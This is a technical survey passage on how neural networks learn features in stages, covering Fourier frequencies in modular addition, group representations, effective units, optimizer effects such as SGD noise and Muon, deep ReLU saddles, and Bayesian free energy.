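A neuron of norm one has the highest utility when every φₖ is zero and all its weight is on the strongest frequency. To see why, let αₖ² be the share of the squared norm at frequency k. The term for frequency k is then at most Mₖαₖ³, where Mₖ is proportional to |x̂ₖ|³. Since the shares add up to one and αₖ³ is never larger than αₖ², the total cannot exceed the largest Mₖ.

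Theorem 5.1 of Kunin and colleagues describes the best neuron explicitly. Its vectors u, v and w are cosines of the strongest frequency ξ, with equal amplitudes and with phases that satisfy

phase of u + phase of v = phase of w + phase of x̂_ξ,

up to full turns. Its utility is √(2/27) |x̂_ξ|³ / p^(3/2).

The theorem also states, incorrectly, that the utility has no other local maxima. If a neuron has all its weight on a weaker frequency, moving a small fraction ε² of its squared norm to the strongest one reduces the weaker frequency's term by order ε² but increases the stronger frequency's term by only order ε³. The utility therefore falls, so every frequency present in x has its own local maxima. In a linear network, both changes are of order ε², and a neuron can move from a weaker mode to a stronger one.

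A neuron can thus settle on a frequency that is not the strongest. While its weights are small, their components at different frequencies grow independently. If the phases already match and ûₖ, v̂ₖ and ŵₖ all have magnitude m, then m grows at a rate proportional to |x̂ₖ|³m². Under this equation, m becomes infinite at a time proportional to 1/(|x̂ₖ|³m₀), where m₀ is the initial value of m. A neuron with matching phases will therefore settle on a frequency half as strong as another only if m₀ is more than eight times as large at the weaker frequency. Mismatched phases delay growth and can shift this threshold.

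### Fitting a frequency with six neurons

Once a neuron has aligned with frequency ξ, u · x(a) and v · x(b) are cosine waves in a and in b. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the sum of their angles plus half the cosine of the difference:

cos A cos B = ½ cos(A + B) + ½ cos(A − B).

The cosine of the sum depends on a + b, as the task requires, and the phase condition aligns it with the corresponding wave in the target. But the neuron also produces waves that depend on a − b, 2a and 2b, and other terms that do not belong in the output.

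For a generic frequency, the earlier formula for a single neuron's loss reduction, U²/(2E[f²]), gives |x̂_ξ|²/(9p). This is only a ninth of the reduction available from the whole frequency, because the unwanted terms make up eight ninths of the neuron's average squared output.

Several neurons with different phases can cancel the unwanted terms. For example, suppose the phase of x̂_ξ is zero and six neurons have equal amplitudes. The phases of u and v sum to 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300° in the six neurons, and their difference alternates between 0° and 180°. The phase condition then determines w, and all the unwanted terms cancel while the waves in a + b add up. The same pattern with four neurons fails because the waves in 2a and 2b no longer cancel.

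In Theorem 5.2, Kunin and colleagues prove that neurons aligned with ξ can lower the loss by at most |x̂_ξ|²/p, and that any group of six or more can reach this limit. A group that reaches it outputs exactly the part of x(a + b) that has frequency ξ. The residual then no longer contains that frequency, so the utility of the dormant neurons keeps its form but loses the term for ξ.

The next group therefore aligns with the strongest remaining frequency. This does not change the first group, because output waves of different frequencies are orthogonal and the loss splits into a separate part for each group. AGF thus predicts that the network learns the frequencies in decreasing order of |x̂ₖ|. A width of 3p is enough to learn them all, since there are at most p/2 frequencies and each needs six neurons.

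### Activating a whole group at once

To simplify the analysis, Kunin and colleagues let all the neurons in a group activate at the same moment. Otherwise, the first neuron would lower the loss by only a ninth of the full amount, and later activations would have to produce the rest of the drop.

The simplification probably does not change the order when the frequencies differ clearly in strength. After one neuron has settled, a dormant neuron with exactly the same phases has no utility left, but dormant neurons aligned with that frequency keep eight ninths of their utility when averaged over random phases. If the next frequency is half as strong, its highest utility is an eighth of the first frequency's original value, so the first frequency's remaining utility is still about seven times as large. The theorems do not cover these intermediate stages.

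Kunin and colleagues also argue that neurons aligned with one frequency stay aligned while they grow. Their proof overlooks a case. The gradient for u contains the cube of a wave of frequency ξ, and

cos³ z = ¾ cos z + ¼ cos 3z.

If x also contains the frequency 3ξ, the gradient can therefore push a neuron partly towards it until the unwanted terms cancel. Marchetti and colleagues, whose paper shares its two lead authors with the first, assume alignment during a drop. They prove that the product terms alone never break the alignment, but note that the unwanted terms can. In their experiments, neurons stayed mostly concentrated on one component during the drops, and more so when the initial weights were smaller.

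### Three frequencies and 18 neurons

Kunin and colleagues tested the prediction with p = 20 and a network of 18 neurons. They built x from three cosine waves at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. A coefficient of 10 gives a wave an amplitude of 2 × 10/20 = 1, so the three amplitudes are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The loss starts at (100 + 25 + 6.25)/20 = 6.5625.

| Frequency | Coefficient | Highest utility | Loss drop | Loss afterwards | Minimum wait at equal norm |
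|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.04 | 5 | 1.5625 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 0.3125 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.048 | 0.3125 | 0 | 64 |

Halving the coefficient divides the loss drop by four and the utility by eight. Both quantities rank the frequencies in the same order, but as the coefficient gets smaller, the waits lengthen much faster than the loss drops shrink.

The last column gives the lower bound on the activation time, relative to the first row. A dormant neuron of small norm μ takes at least about 1/(3Uμ) units of time to activate, where U is the highest utility. If the largest dormant norm were 0.001 at the start of every plateau, the bounds would be about 110, 880 and 7,000. The actual activation times need not be in the ratio 1 : 8 : 64, because the largest dormant norm changes from one plateau to the next, and with κ = 3 the activation time is very sensitive to it.

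During training, the network learned the three frequencies one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Kunin and colleagues also ran AGF numerically from the same initial weights, and its curves closely matched those of gradient descent. By the end, the eighteen neurons, just enough for three groups of six, had formed groups by frequency, with their phases spread out within each group.

This agreement supports the whole procedure, including the turning and the carryover of norms, better than the formula for the waits alone could. But it is only one example, and the gaps between its coefficients are large. The alignment proof also fails for the pair of frequencies 1 and 3, but the simulation suggests that the resulting push is too weak to change the order here.

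### One-hot encodings

Most studies of modular addition use one-hot vectors, in which a single entry is one and all the others are zero. Every Fourier coefficient of such a vector has magnitude one. For odd p, all the frequencies therefore have the same maximum utility, and learning any one of them lowers the squared loss by 1/p. The data don't set an order for learning the frequencies, and which one each neuron learns depends on the initial weights.

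He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this case with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. They trained 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. Every neuron's weights ended up close to a single cosine wave, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Because both numbers passed through the same input weights, the phase condition simplified to the output phase being twice the input phase. For quadratic networks, they proved that the frequency with the largest initial magnitude and the smallest phase error outgrows the others within each neuron. Marchetti and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only the first frequency learned, not a sequence of steps.

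*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the Fourier waves from the training data, whereas a Fourier analysis of the weights presupposes that waves are the right components. When the weights are near zero, the gradient depends on how often each pair of inputs occurs with each label. For modular addition, these statistics form matrices that shift a vector cyclically. The order of the shifts doesn't affect the result, so the matrices share a set of eigenvectors, which are the Fourier waves. Each frequency of a neuron then follows its own equations, and the frequency that would grow to infinity first dominates the neuron.

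Wang and colleagues also include weight decay, a force that constantly shrinks all the weights. With κ = 3, growth from small weights is slow, so weight decay can stop it altogether. A frequency survives only if its initial weights are large enough and well enough aligned to outgrow the decay. In an experiment, they gave a tenth of the training examples random labels and held back a fifth of all pairs for testing:

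- Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training labels and got none of the test pairs right.
- With a decay coefficient of 0.0001, it reached almost 100 percent on the training and test pairs, including the random labels.
- With 0.0005, it still generalized but no longer fit the random labels.
- With 0.001, training did not converge.

In these experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew had weights concentrated on one frequency. AGF has no such threshold because it leaves out weight decay.

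### From addition to groups

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set in which any two elements combine into another element and every element has an inverse. The six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle form another group, D₃. The order in which elements are combined matters in D₃, because rotating the triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from doing the same reflection first.

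Irreducible representations take over the role of frequencies. A representation of dimension n assigns an n × n matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. For addition modulo p, every irreducible representation has dimension one and corresponds to a frequency. D₃ has three:

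- the trivial representation, which assigns 1 to every element;
- the sign representation, which assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to reflections;
- a representation of dimension two, made of the usual matrices that rotate and reflect the plane.

Marchetti and colleagues extend the AGF analysis to sequences of k elements from any finite group. The network receives an encoding of each element, again a rearranged copy of a fixed vector x, and must output the encoding of their product. The activation is a polynomial of degree k. As in modular addition, only the term that multiplies responses to all k elements contributes to the utility, and it splits into one part for each representation.

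The Fourier coefficient x̂ of a representation is now an n × n matrix. Its operator norm ‖x̂‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Among the representations the network has not yet learned, the highest utility belongs to the one with the largest score

‖x̂‖^(k+1) / (C n)^((k−1)/2).

C is 1 if the representation is real. Otherwise C is 2, because real weights must then include both the representation and its complex conjugate. The denominator comes from fixing the neuron's norm. Each of the neuron's k + 1 weight vectors contributes a factor of 1/√(Cn), and the representation's part of the utility contributes a factor of Cn.

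For k = 2 and addition modulo an odd number p, n = 1 and C = 2 for every frequency except zero. The score is then |x̂|³/√2, which gives the same order as Theorem 5.1. If p is even, the frequency p/2 is real and has C = 1. With a one-hot encoding, its score is √2 times that of the others, so the data give that frequency an advantage.

### The effect of dimension on the order

With a one-hot encoding, ‖x̂‖ = 1 for every representation, so dimension and C alone determine the score. For D₃, the sign representation has a score of 1 at every sequence length. The two-dimensional representation's score is 0.71 for k = 2, 0.5 for k = 3, 0.35 for k = 4 and 0.25 for k = 5. AGF therefore predicts that the network learns the sign representation first, by a wider margin for longer sequences.

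The score ranks the sign ahead of the two-dimensional representation, even though learning the sign lowers the loss less. Learning a representation lowers the loss by C n times the sum of the squared entries of x̂, divided by twice the number of elements in the group. For D₃ with one-hot inputs, the drop is 1/12 for the sign and 4/12 for the two-dimensional representation.

Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on D₃ with sequence lengths k from 2 to 5. The sign representation appeared first, and the gap between the two representations widened as k increased. However, they also raised the initialization scale from 2 × 10⁻⁷ at k = 2 to 2 × 10⁻³ at k = 5, and used a lower learning rate for k = 2, so the results are stronger evidence for the predicted order than for the effect of sequence length on the gap. The small gap at k = 2 could explain why earlier experiments on pairs of elements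 had not clearly shown lower-dimensional representations emerging first.

Other experiments, on commutative and non-commutative groups, also followed the predicted order. Marchetti and colleagues designed many of the encodings to make the steps visible by spacing out the strengths of the representations and giving the lower-dimensional ones more power. They report that representations with similar power tend to be learned at the same time, so not every encoding produces clean steps.

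The activation needs a term of degree k in its expansion around zero. On cyclic groups, networks with ReLU learned the representations in a similar order to polynomial networks, as did networks with tanh for k = 3 and with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, for k = 2. Several representations appeared more or less together with tanh for k = 2, because tanh has no quadratic term, and with GELU for k = 3, because GELU has no cubic term.

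### Which representation a neuron chooses

The score identifies the best direction for a dormant neuron, but not where a neuron with random initial weights ends up. For products of two group elements with one-hot inputs, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability one, each neuron converges to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. If the representation has dimension above one, the neuron's Fourier coefficients become rank-one matrices. The three coefficients also align, so that each is proportional to a product of the other two or their conjugate transposes. For frequencies, this reduces to the phase condition.

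The proof keeps each of the neuron's three weight vectors at a fixed length and lets only their directions change. It also assumes that the network's output is tiny, so that the cross-entropy loss is almost linear in the output and the neurons do not affect one another. It then has three steps:

1. Each neuron climbs an energy function that has the same form as its utility at the start of training.
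2. Any resting point with positive energy that mixes representations, or has a coefficient of rank above one, is a saddle with some uphill direction. The remaining unwanted resting points are either saddles too or reachable only from exceptional starting points.
3. A random starting point leads to a saddle or one of these exceptions with probability zero, which leaves only the resting points with one representation and rank one.

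The result applies only to the linearized loss. He et al. show that training on the true loss stays close to training on the linearized loss over any fixed stretch of time if the output scale is small enough, but this does not extend to infinite time. The theorem also does not describe an order of activation, because the neurons cannot grow during this stage. In a separate later stage, the directions stay fixed and only the scale of the output increases.

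In their simulations on the group of all 24 permutations of four objects, more neurons settled on higher-dimensional representations, even though lower-dimensional ones allow higher energy. He and colleagues attribute this to the random initial weights. A representation of dimension n accounts for n² of the coordinates of the initial weights, so larger representations usually start with more weight, and training amplifies this advantage. For addition modulo an odd number, all the representations have the same dimension, and the neurons spread evenly over the frequencies.

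These results contradict the claim in Theorem 5.1 that all neurons converge to the strongest frequency, but agree with the calculation that every frequency has its own local maxima. They are also consistent with the order on D₃, because a representation that attracts few neurons can still appear first if those neurons grow faster. But the score is calculated for the best possible direction, so it alone cannot guarantee the order when the initial weights favour one representation and the utility favours another.

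### Longer sequences and deeper networks

A two-layer network pays a high price for long sequences because it has to build a product of k responses out of sums. For two responses, it can use the identity

z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)²,

which takes two quadratic neurons. A product of k responses takes 2^(k−1) neurons with activation z^k, and no smaller number is enough. For addition modulo p, the construction of Marchetti and colleagues uses (k + 1)2^(k−1) neurons per frequency. This gives six neurons for k = 2, as in Theorem 5.2, but 1,152 for k = 8.

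They tested the formula in 2,205 training runs with k from 2 to 6, groups of 2 to 22 elements and up to 378 neurons. The width networks needed to learn the task grew roughly as the formula predicts. Some narrower networks reached a low loss by finding partial solutions, though their training was often unstable.

Deeper networks can avoid the exponential growth because they can combine group elements in stages. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, can multiply the first two elements, then multiply the result by the third, and so on. A network with several hidden layers can instead multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel and then combine the results. The constructions compare as follows for k = 8 and p = 21, which has ten frequencies.

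| Network | Hidden neurons | Sequential steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | 11,520 | 1 |
| Recurrent | 60, reused at each step | 7 |
| Three hidden layers | 240 + 120 + 60 = 420 | 3 |

Marchetti and colleagues constructed the weights of the deeper networks directly and did not prove that gradient descent finds them. They did train recurrent networks on groups that combine two copies of modular addition. The networks learned the representations one at a time, and their recurrent weights mostly connected neurons that belonged to the same representation, as in the construction.

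## What besides the data decides the order

In modular addition, the strengths of the frequencies favour one learning order, but a neuron's initial weights can still lead it to learn a weaker frequency. Zhang and colleagues explain more generally when the spacing between learning steps comes from the data and when it comes from the initial weights. Their account covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, and it makes precise the common remark that networks learn simple functions first.

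### Effective units

Zhang and colleagues measure the complexity of a solution by the smallest number of units (hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) that the same architecture needs to compute it. In a linear network, this number of effective units is the rank of the map from input to output. In ReLU networks it corresponds to the number of kinks, and in convolutional and attention networks to the number of kernels or heads in use.

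A wide network can have few effective units. Neurons with zero weights don't count. Two ReLU neurons count as one if all the weights of the first are γ times those of the second, for some positive γ. The first then outputs γ² times what the second does, so we can delete it and multiply the second's output weight by 1 + γ² without changing the function. In a linear network, a neuron is redundant whenever its weights are a weighted sum of the other neurons' weights.

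Gradient flow preserves each of these relations. For example, if one ReLU neuron's weights are γ times another's, its gradients are also γ times the other's. The weights that satisfy such a relation form an invariant manifold, a surface that gradient flow never leaves.

These surfaces connect the saddles. At a saddle with h effective units, a small change to the weights that breaks exactly one relation puts the network on a surface with h + 1 effective units. The network then moves along this surface to a critical point, which is usually another saddle if h + 1 units cannot fit the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that such paths exist, but they do not prove that training follows them. Random initial weights break all the relations at once, each by a small amount. Training stays near one of the surfaces only if one of these violations grows much faster than the rest.

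The number of effective units also does not determine which feature comes next. A linear network with ten modes has 10 critical points of rank one and 45 of rank two, if we count those that give the same function only once. According to Zhang and colleagues, which of these points the network approaches during training is a non-trivial open problem.

### Separation by direction and by unit

In a linear network, where κ = 2, the data make one violation outgrow the others. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the equations that hold near the origin. Let the initial weights have size ε, and let s₁ and s₂ be the two largest singular values of the covariance between targets and inputs. When a neuron's component along the strongest mode reaches order one, the rest of its weights have size of order

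ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

If ε = 10⁻⁶ and s₂ is half of s₁, the rest is of order 0.001. If s₂ is 90 percent of s₁, it is of order 0.25, so the two modes barely separate. All the neurons grow along the same mode, and the drop raises the network's rank by one rather than adding a neuron.

With κ = 3, the initial weights can separate the units even if the data do not. Compare two units that start at 0.001 and 0.0009. If each grows at a rate equal to its size, as with κ = 2, the second is at 0.9 when the first reaches 1. If the rate is instead the square of its size, as with κ = 3, the second is still at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1, at time 999. A small initial lead therefore lets a single unit leave the saddle while the others stay near it.

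Zhang and colleagues derive this separation for quadratic networks and linear attention with a single output, again from the equations near the origin. When one unit reaches order one, all the others are still of order ε. They apply the same reasoning to later drops without a full proof, and they conjecture a stronger separation for activations of higher degree.

Some networks do not fit either pattern. A tanh network is almost linear near zero, so its weights first line up along one direction. But two tanh neurons with proportional weights do not behave as one, and gradient flow does not keep their weights proportional. Zhang and colleagues therefore make no prediction about what happens after the first drop, and think that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. In their simulation, a network with the activation z · tanh(z), which is roughly quadratic near zero,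 did learn one unit at a time.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that ReLU networks, which have κ = 2, separate by direction, as linear networks do. On orthogonal inputs, the conjecture leaves out an important effect of the initial weights. Town and colleagues prove that the initial signs of a neuron's responses determine which points it can cover, so different neurons turn towards different directions. The conjecture is more plausible for data on which most neurons can reach the same few directions.

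### Changing the data and the initial weights

To separate the two mechanisms in simulations, Zhang and colleagues gave the data three modes with strengths proportional to 1, 2^(−p) and 3^(−p), scaled to sum to 1. They trained a linear network with 100 neurons and a linear attention model with 25 heads. The strengths are about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 when p = 1, and one third each when p = 0.

Lowering p shortened the plateaus in both models. At p = 0, the linear network kept only its first plateau and then learned all three modes at once. This agrees with the activation time of 1/s for a mode of strength s. The three times are about 1.8, 3.7 and 5.5 for p = 1, and all 3 for p = 0. The attention model still learned in steps at p = 0, because its heads started with different weights.

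The number of units had the opposite pattern of effects. With p = 1, adding neurons hardly changed the loss curve of the linear network, but adding heads shortened the plateaus of the attention model. Zhang and colleagues had predicted this because a larger random sample of initial weights leaves smaller gaps between neighbouring values.

They also trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁶. The loss had two main drops, each as another singular value of the input weights grew. The singular values below, computed from the images and labels, govern the two plateaus in the linear network.

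| Digits | First plateau | Second plateau | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4.20 | 3.90 | 1.08 |
| 0 and 8 | 5.21 | 5.21 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 7 | 4.13 | 3.26 | 1.27 |
| 3 and 5 | 4.62 | 1.38 | 3.35 |

A smaller second value delays the second drop. The plateau between the drops was indeed longer for pairs that are harder to distinguish, such as 3 and 5. The agreement is only approximate, but it was observed on real images rather than data designed to produce steps.

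### Neurons that start in a bad direction

The difference between κ = 2 and larger κ also determines whether a dormant neuron's starting direction still matters as α goes to zero. Kunin and colleagues answer this with a scaling argument. If θ(t) solves the equations for a dormant neuron, then

α θ(α^(κ−2) t)

solves them for initial weights that are α times as large. The neuron passes through the same directions at every scale, only at a different speed.

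Suppose we make the initial weights a thousand times smaller. For κ = 2, the neuron takes as long to turn as before, but the wait for activation grows like log(1/α), so the share of the plateau spent turning shrinks toward zero as α does. For κ = 3, turning and the wait both take a thousand times as long, so the share stays the same. Kunin and colleagues conclude that alignment is instantaneous in rescaled time for almost all starting directions if and only if κ = 2.

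A quadratic neuron with one input shows what this means for the order. Its output is a(wx)², so its utility is c a w², where c is the average of x² times the residual. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = c w²,  dw/dt = 2c a w.

In the best direction, a = 0.58 and w = 0.82 at norm one. Suppose one neuron starts in this direction with norm 0.001 and has c = 1. It activates at t ≈ 865. A second neuron receives a different input with c = 2, so its feature is twice as strong. It starts with the same norm, but its output weight has the wrong sign (a = −0.0005, w = 0.00087). Its norm first falls by half while a rises to zero, so it activates at t ≈ 1,786, after the neuron with the weaker feature.

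Smaller initial weights do not change this result. With norms of 10⁻⁶, both times are about a thousand times longer, and the second neuron still takes about twice as long as the first. But in a linear network, smaller initial weights make the starting direction matter less relative to feature strength. Turning delayed the linear neuron that started at −40° in an earlier example by about 2.4 units of time, whatever its initial norm. If its feature has strength 2 and its norm is 0.0001, it activates at t ≈ 5.8, before an aligned neuron with strength 1, which activates at t ≈ 9.2.

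With κ = 3, the neuron with a, w and c as above loses only because no neuron with a better starting direction receives the same input. In a wide network, some neuron is likely to start close to the best direction for the strongest feature. A larger gap between the features also makes the data more likely to determine the order, and in modular addition the gaps are large because utility depends on the cube of the coefficient. The data therefore often determine the order in practice for κ = 3 too, but the limit of small weights does not guarantee it.

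### Larger initial weights

The theory describes the limit as the initial weights approach zero, but real networks start with weights of ordinary size. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, larger random initial weights gradually shortened the plateaus, and training passed farther from the saddles. At intermediate scales, the plateaus were less pronounced, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

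In the earlier example with two linear neurons of strengths 2 and 1, the steps can disappear while the order stays the same. With α = 0.1, the stronger neuron reaches half its final strength at t ≈ 1.3 and the weaker one at t ≈ 2.3. The weaker neuron takes about 2.2 units of time to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final strength, so the two drops in the loss overlap with no plateau between them.

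The rank of the initial weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights of low rank plus a small random perturbation. These weights lie far from any saddle but close to a surface with few effective units. The loss fell exponentially from the start, then went through plateaus and drops as the network's rank increased. When the initial rank already matched the target's, the loss fell quickly in a single drop and the final weights were still low-rank, so a fast exponential fall is not a reliable sign of lazy training.

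Based on these simulations, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the distance from the initial weights to surfaces with few effective units determines how strongly a network learns features. Initializing with small weights is one way to start near such a surface, since zero lies on all of them.

### Noise from mini-batches

Gradient flow averages over all the data, but in practice each training step usually uses a small random batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues model the resulting error in the gradient as random noise whose size depends on the current weights. They assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, balanced weights across the layers, and a network that stays aligned with the target's modes. Each mode then follows its own equation with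 a noise term.

Let u be the current strength of a mode and s its final strength. For a two-layer network and labels without errors, the noise adds variance to u at the rate

8 (η/b) (s − u)² u²,

where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. This rate is zero when u is zero and when the mode is fully learned, and it peaks halfway through the drop. The noise therefore does not dislodge a mode that the network has already learned.

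On the plateau, the noise is proportional to u, so it randomly shifts the logarithm of u while the mode grows. For s = 1, α = 10⁻⁶, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 64, the formula implies a typical shift of about 0.13, compared with the total growth of about 27.6 that the logarithm needs. Such a shift changes the time of the drop by about half a percent. At these settings, noise could plausibly swap the order of two modes only if their strengths were almost equal.

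The experiments support the order more than the timing. Corlouer and colleagues trained linear networks of four and six layers with SGD. The networks learned the modes in decreasing order of strength, as under gradient descent, but typically more slowly. The weights were not exactly balanced or aligned, so the order did not depend on those assumptions. But in one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the noise model took about 30.

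The derivation cannot show whether noise mixes different modes, because the alignment assumption rules out such mixing. Noise may also affect the final solution in other networks. The paper cites work by Pesme and others on diagonal linear networks, in which stochastic training favoured solutions with fewer non-zero coefficients than gradient flow did.

### Muon and the loss of the order

A different optimizer can remove the usual order even without noise. Muon, for example, has recently become popular for training language models, including DeepSeek-V4, because it learns quickly. The gradient for a weight matrix is also a matrix, so it has singular values. Muon approximately sets every non-zero singular value to 1 before each step, so a weak mode receives as large an update as a strong one.

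Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified version that does this exactly and uses no momentum. In a two-layer linear network, both weights of a mode then grow at a constant rate, rather than in proportion to each other. Their product grows like t², so a mode of strength s finishes in a time proportional to √s. A mode of strength 4 therefore takes twice as long as a mode of strength 1, and the weaker mode finishes first. Under gradient flow, the stronger mode would activate first, in a quarter of the time. The growth has no slow start, so there are no plateaus. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this result to earlier work by Vasudeva and others.

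They prove a similar theorem for linear attention, assuming that there are as many heads as principal components and that each head starts aligned with one of them. All the heads grow at once. For very long prompts, the head for a component of variance γ finishes after a time proportional to γ^(−1/3). The component with the largest variance still finishes first, as under gradient flow, but only narrowly. For example, a component of variance 2 takes 0.79 times as long as one of variance 1. So Muon reverses the order of completion in linear networks but not in this model.

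The full version of Muon showed similar behaviour in a convolutional network. Dragutinović and colleagues trained the network on handwritten digits, each with an added pixel whose position also indicated the label. With Muon, the network used both the digit and the pixel from early on, whereas with SGD it relied on the digit for much longer before it began to use the pixel. When the added pixel was dim, SGD did better on images without it, but Muon did better as the pixel was made brighter and became the stronger feature.

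In another task, a linear network had to map four numbers to four vectors. The numbers could come from any of seven sources, each with its own encoding, and the answer could go to any of seven outputs. The network was trained on only 14 of the 49 source-output pairings. With SGD, it also gave the right answers for the other 35, and its shared layer had a rank of about four, the dimension of the task. With the simplified Muon, it fit the training pairings perfectly but failed on most of the others, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

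A small transformer gave a similar result. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it could not. Dragutinović and colleagues think that learning one feature at a time serves as a curriculum that leads the network to reuse what it already has. They chose small tasks that would reveal such a difference, and they leave open how Muon behaves at larger scale. They also point out that nobody yet knows how to train large models with plain SGD, because it becomes unstable.

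### Smooth loss curves

Kunin and colleagues suggest that AGF may still describe the underlying process when a loss curve has no visible steps, if the smooth curve is the sum of many small drops. They cite several studies of this idea. One of them, *Emergence and Scaling Laws in SGD Learning of Shallow Neural Networks* (Ren, Nichani, Wu and Lee, 2025), analyses two-layer networks that learn a target made of many neurons of different strengths. The network learns each target neuron abruptly, but because there are many of them, the total loss falls smoothly, following a power law.

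The formulas for linear networks show how this can happen. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the modes have strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The k-th mode activates at rescaled time k and lowers the loss by 1/(2k²). After k drops, the remaining loss is about 1/(2k), so the loss curve follows 1/(2t), where t is rescaled time. From the tenth drop on, each drop removes less than a tenth of the remaining loss.

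The drops also start to overlap. In ordinary time, the k-th drop takes about 2.2 × k units to go from 10 to 90 percent, while successive drops are at most log(1/α) apart. For α = 10⁻⁶ this maximum gap is 13.8, so from about the sixth mode onwards each drop lasts longer than the gap to the next one. The network still learns the modes in order, but seeing this requires measuring each mode separately. A smooth curve alone is not evidence for AGF, since lazy training produces one too.

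### Deeper networks

Dormant neurons evolve independently in a two-layer network, but in a deeper one the gradient for each layer also depends on the weights of the others. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) therefore treats all the weights as a single vector. Near zero, the output of a ReLU network with L layers scales with the L-th power of this vector's norm. The vector's norm and direction then follow the same equations as a dormant neuron's with κ = L.

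An escape direction is one in which the network can grow without turning, and its escape speed measures how fast it grows there. Bantzis and colleagues prove that extra layers never lower the highest possible escape speed, provided the squared norm of the weights equals the number of layers. They also prove that in the fastest escape direction, the later layers are close to rank one. The singular values of layer ℓ other than the largest account for at most

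8c/(√ℓ − c)

of the sum of their squares, as long as ℓ is greater than c². The constant c depends on how close the fastest escape comes to an upper limit set by the inputs and the initial gradient. If the limit is q times the actual speed, then c = q √(2 log q).

This bound is weak at ordinary depths. A share cannot exceed one, so the bound is informative only if √ℓ is greater than 9c, which begins at layer 19 for q = 1.1 and at about layer 450 for q = 2. The theorem shows how the rank behaves in very deep networks, but not how close the layers of a ten-layer network are to rank one.

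The first layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues construct a data set for which the first weight matrix of the fastest escape direction has rank two and all later ones have rank one. In deep linear networks, every layer has rank one when training leaves the origin. Bantzis and colleagues therefore propose another measure of complexity for deep ReLU networks, the bottleneck rank. This is the smallest number of dimensions that the data can have at an intermediate stage of computing the function. It equals one if every weight matrix after the first has rank one.

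One conjecture is that, after the first step, training visits saddles of increasing bottleneck rank. The evidence for these later steps comes from earlier experiments in which deep ReLU networks showed several plateaus. Even for the first step, the theorem describes the fastest direction, but a random start may lead to a slower one. With more than two layers, κ is above 2, so smaller initial weights do not remove the influence of the starting direction.

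Under Rawal and DeWeese's scaling law for smooth activations, the first wait depends on how many layers start small, not on the total depth. Connections that skip layers can also shorten the wait. Zhang and colleagues compared four-layer linear networks that had no skip connection, a skip connection around one layer, or a skip connection around two. All three learned in steps, and the one with two bypassed layers learned fastest. The weights in bypassed layers can stay near zero while the others grow, so that network behaves much like a two-layer one. ReLU networks behaved similarly. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that, in deep networks as in shallow ones, the degree of the activation in a layer's own weights predicts whether directions or units separate in that layer, but they do not know which layers gain effective units at each step.

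Kumar and Haupt's Neuron Pursuit does not have to predict this because the algorithm adds each neuron itself, so it also cannot test whether ordinary training adds neurons in the same order.

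## What a feature costs in Bayesian model selection

Under gradient flow, the order in which a network learns features depends on how quickly its neurons grow. Bayesian model selection instead ranks features by how much they improve the fit relative to the complexity they add, and more features become worth including as the data grows. For neural networks, this ranking relies on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

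### From squared error to free energy

Suppose a model assigns the probability p(y | x, w) to an output y, given an input x and weights w. Let L(w) be the average of −log p(y | x, w) over n data points. The prior φ(w) is a probability density over the weights before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, whose density is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL(w)). The normalizing constant is the evidence,

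Z = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw,

which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. The free energy is F = −log Z. If two models are equally probable beforehand and their free energies differ by 3, the one with the lower value is e³ ≈ 20 times as probable afterwards.

To apply this to squared error, we treat each output as the network's prediction plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Then

−log p(y | x, w) = (y − f(x))²/(2σ²) + constant.

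Apart from the constant, L is the squared loss of the earlier sections divided by σ². Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) sets σ to 0.1 in an experiment with linear networks, which multiplies the squared loss by 100. Such a factor changes only the speed of training under gradient flow, but it shifts the balance between fit and complexity in the free energy, because the noise level affects only the fit term.

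### The learning coefficient

Watanabe proved that, for large n,

F = nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + remainder,

where w₀ is an optimal setting of the weights and the remainder stays bounded in probability. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity, and the multiplicity m is a whole number, usually small.

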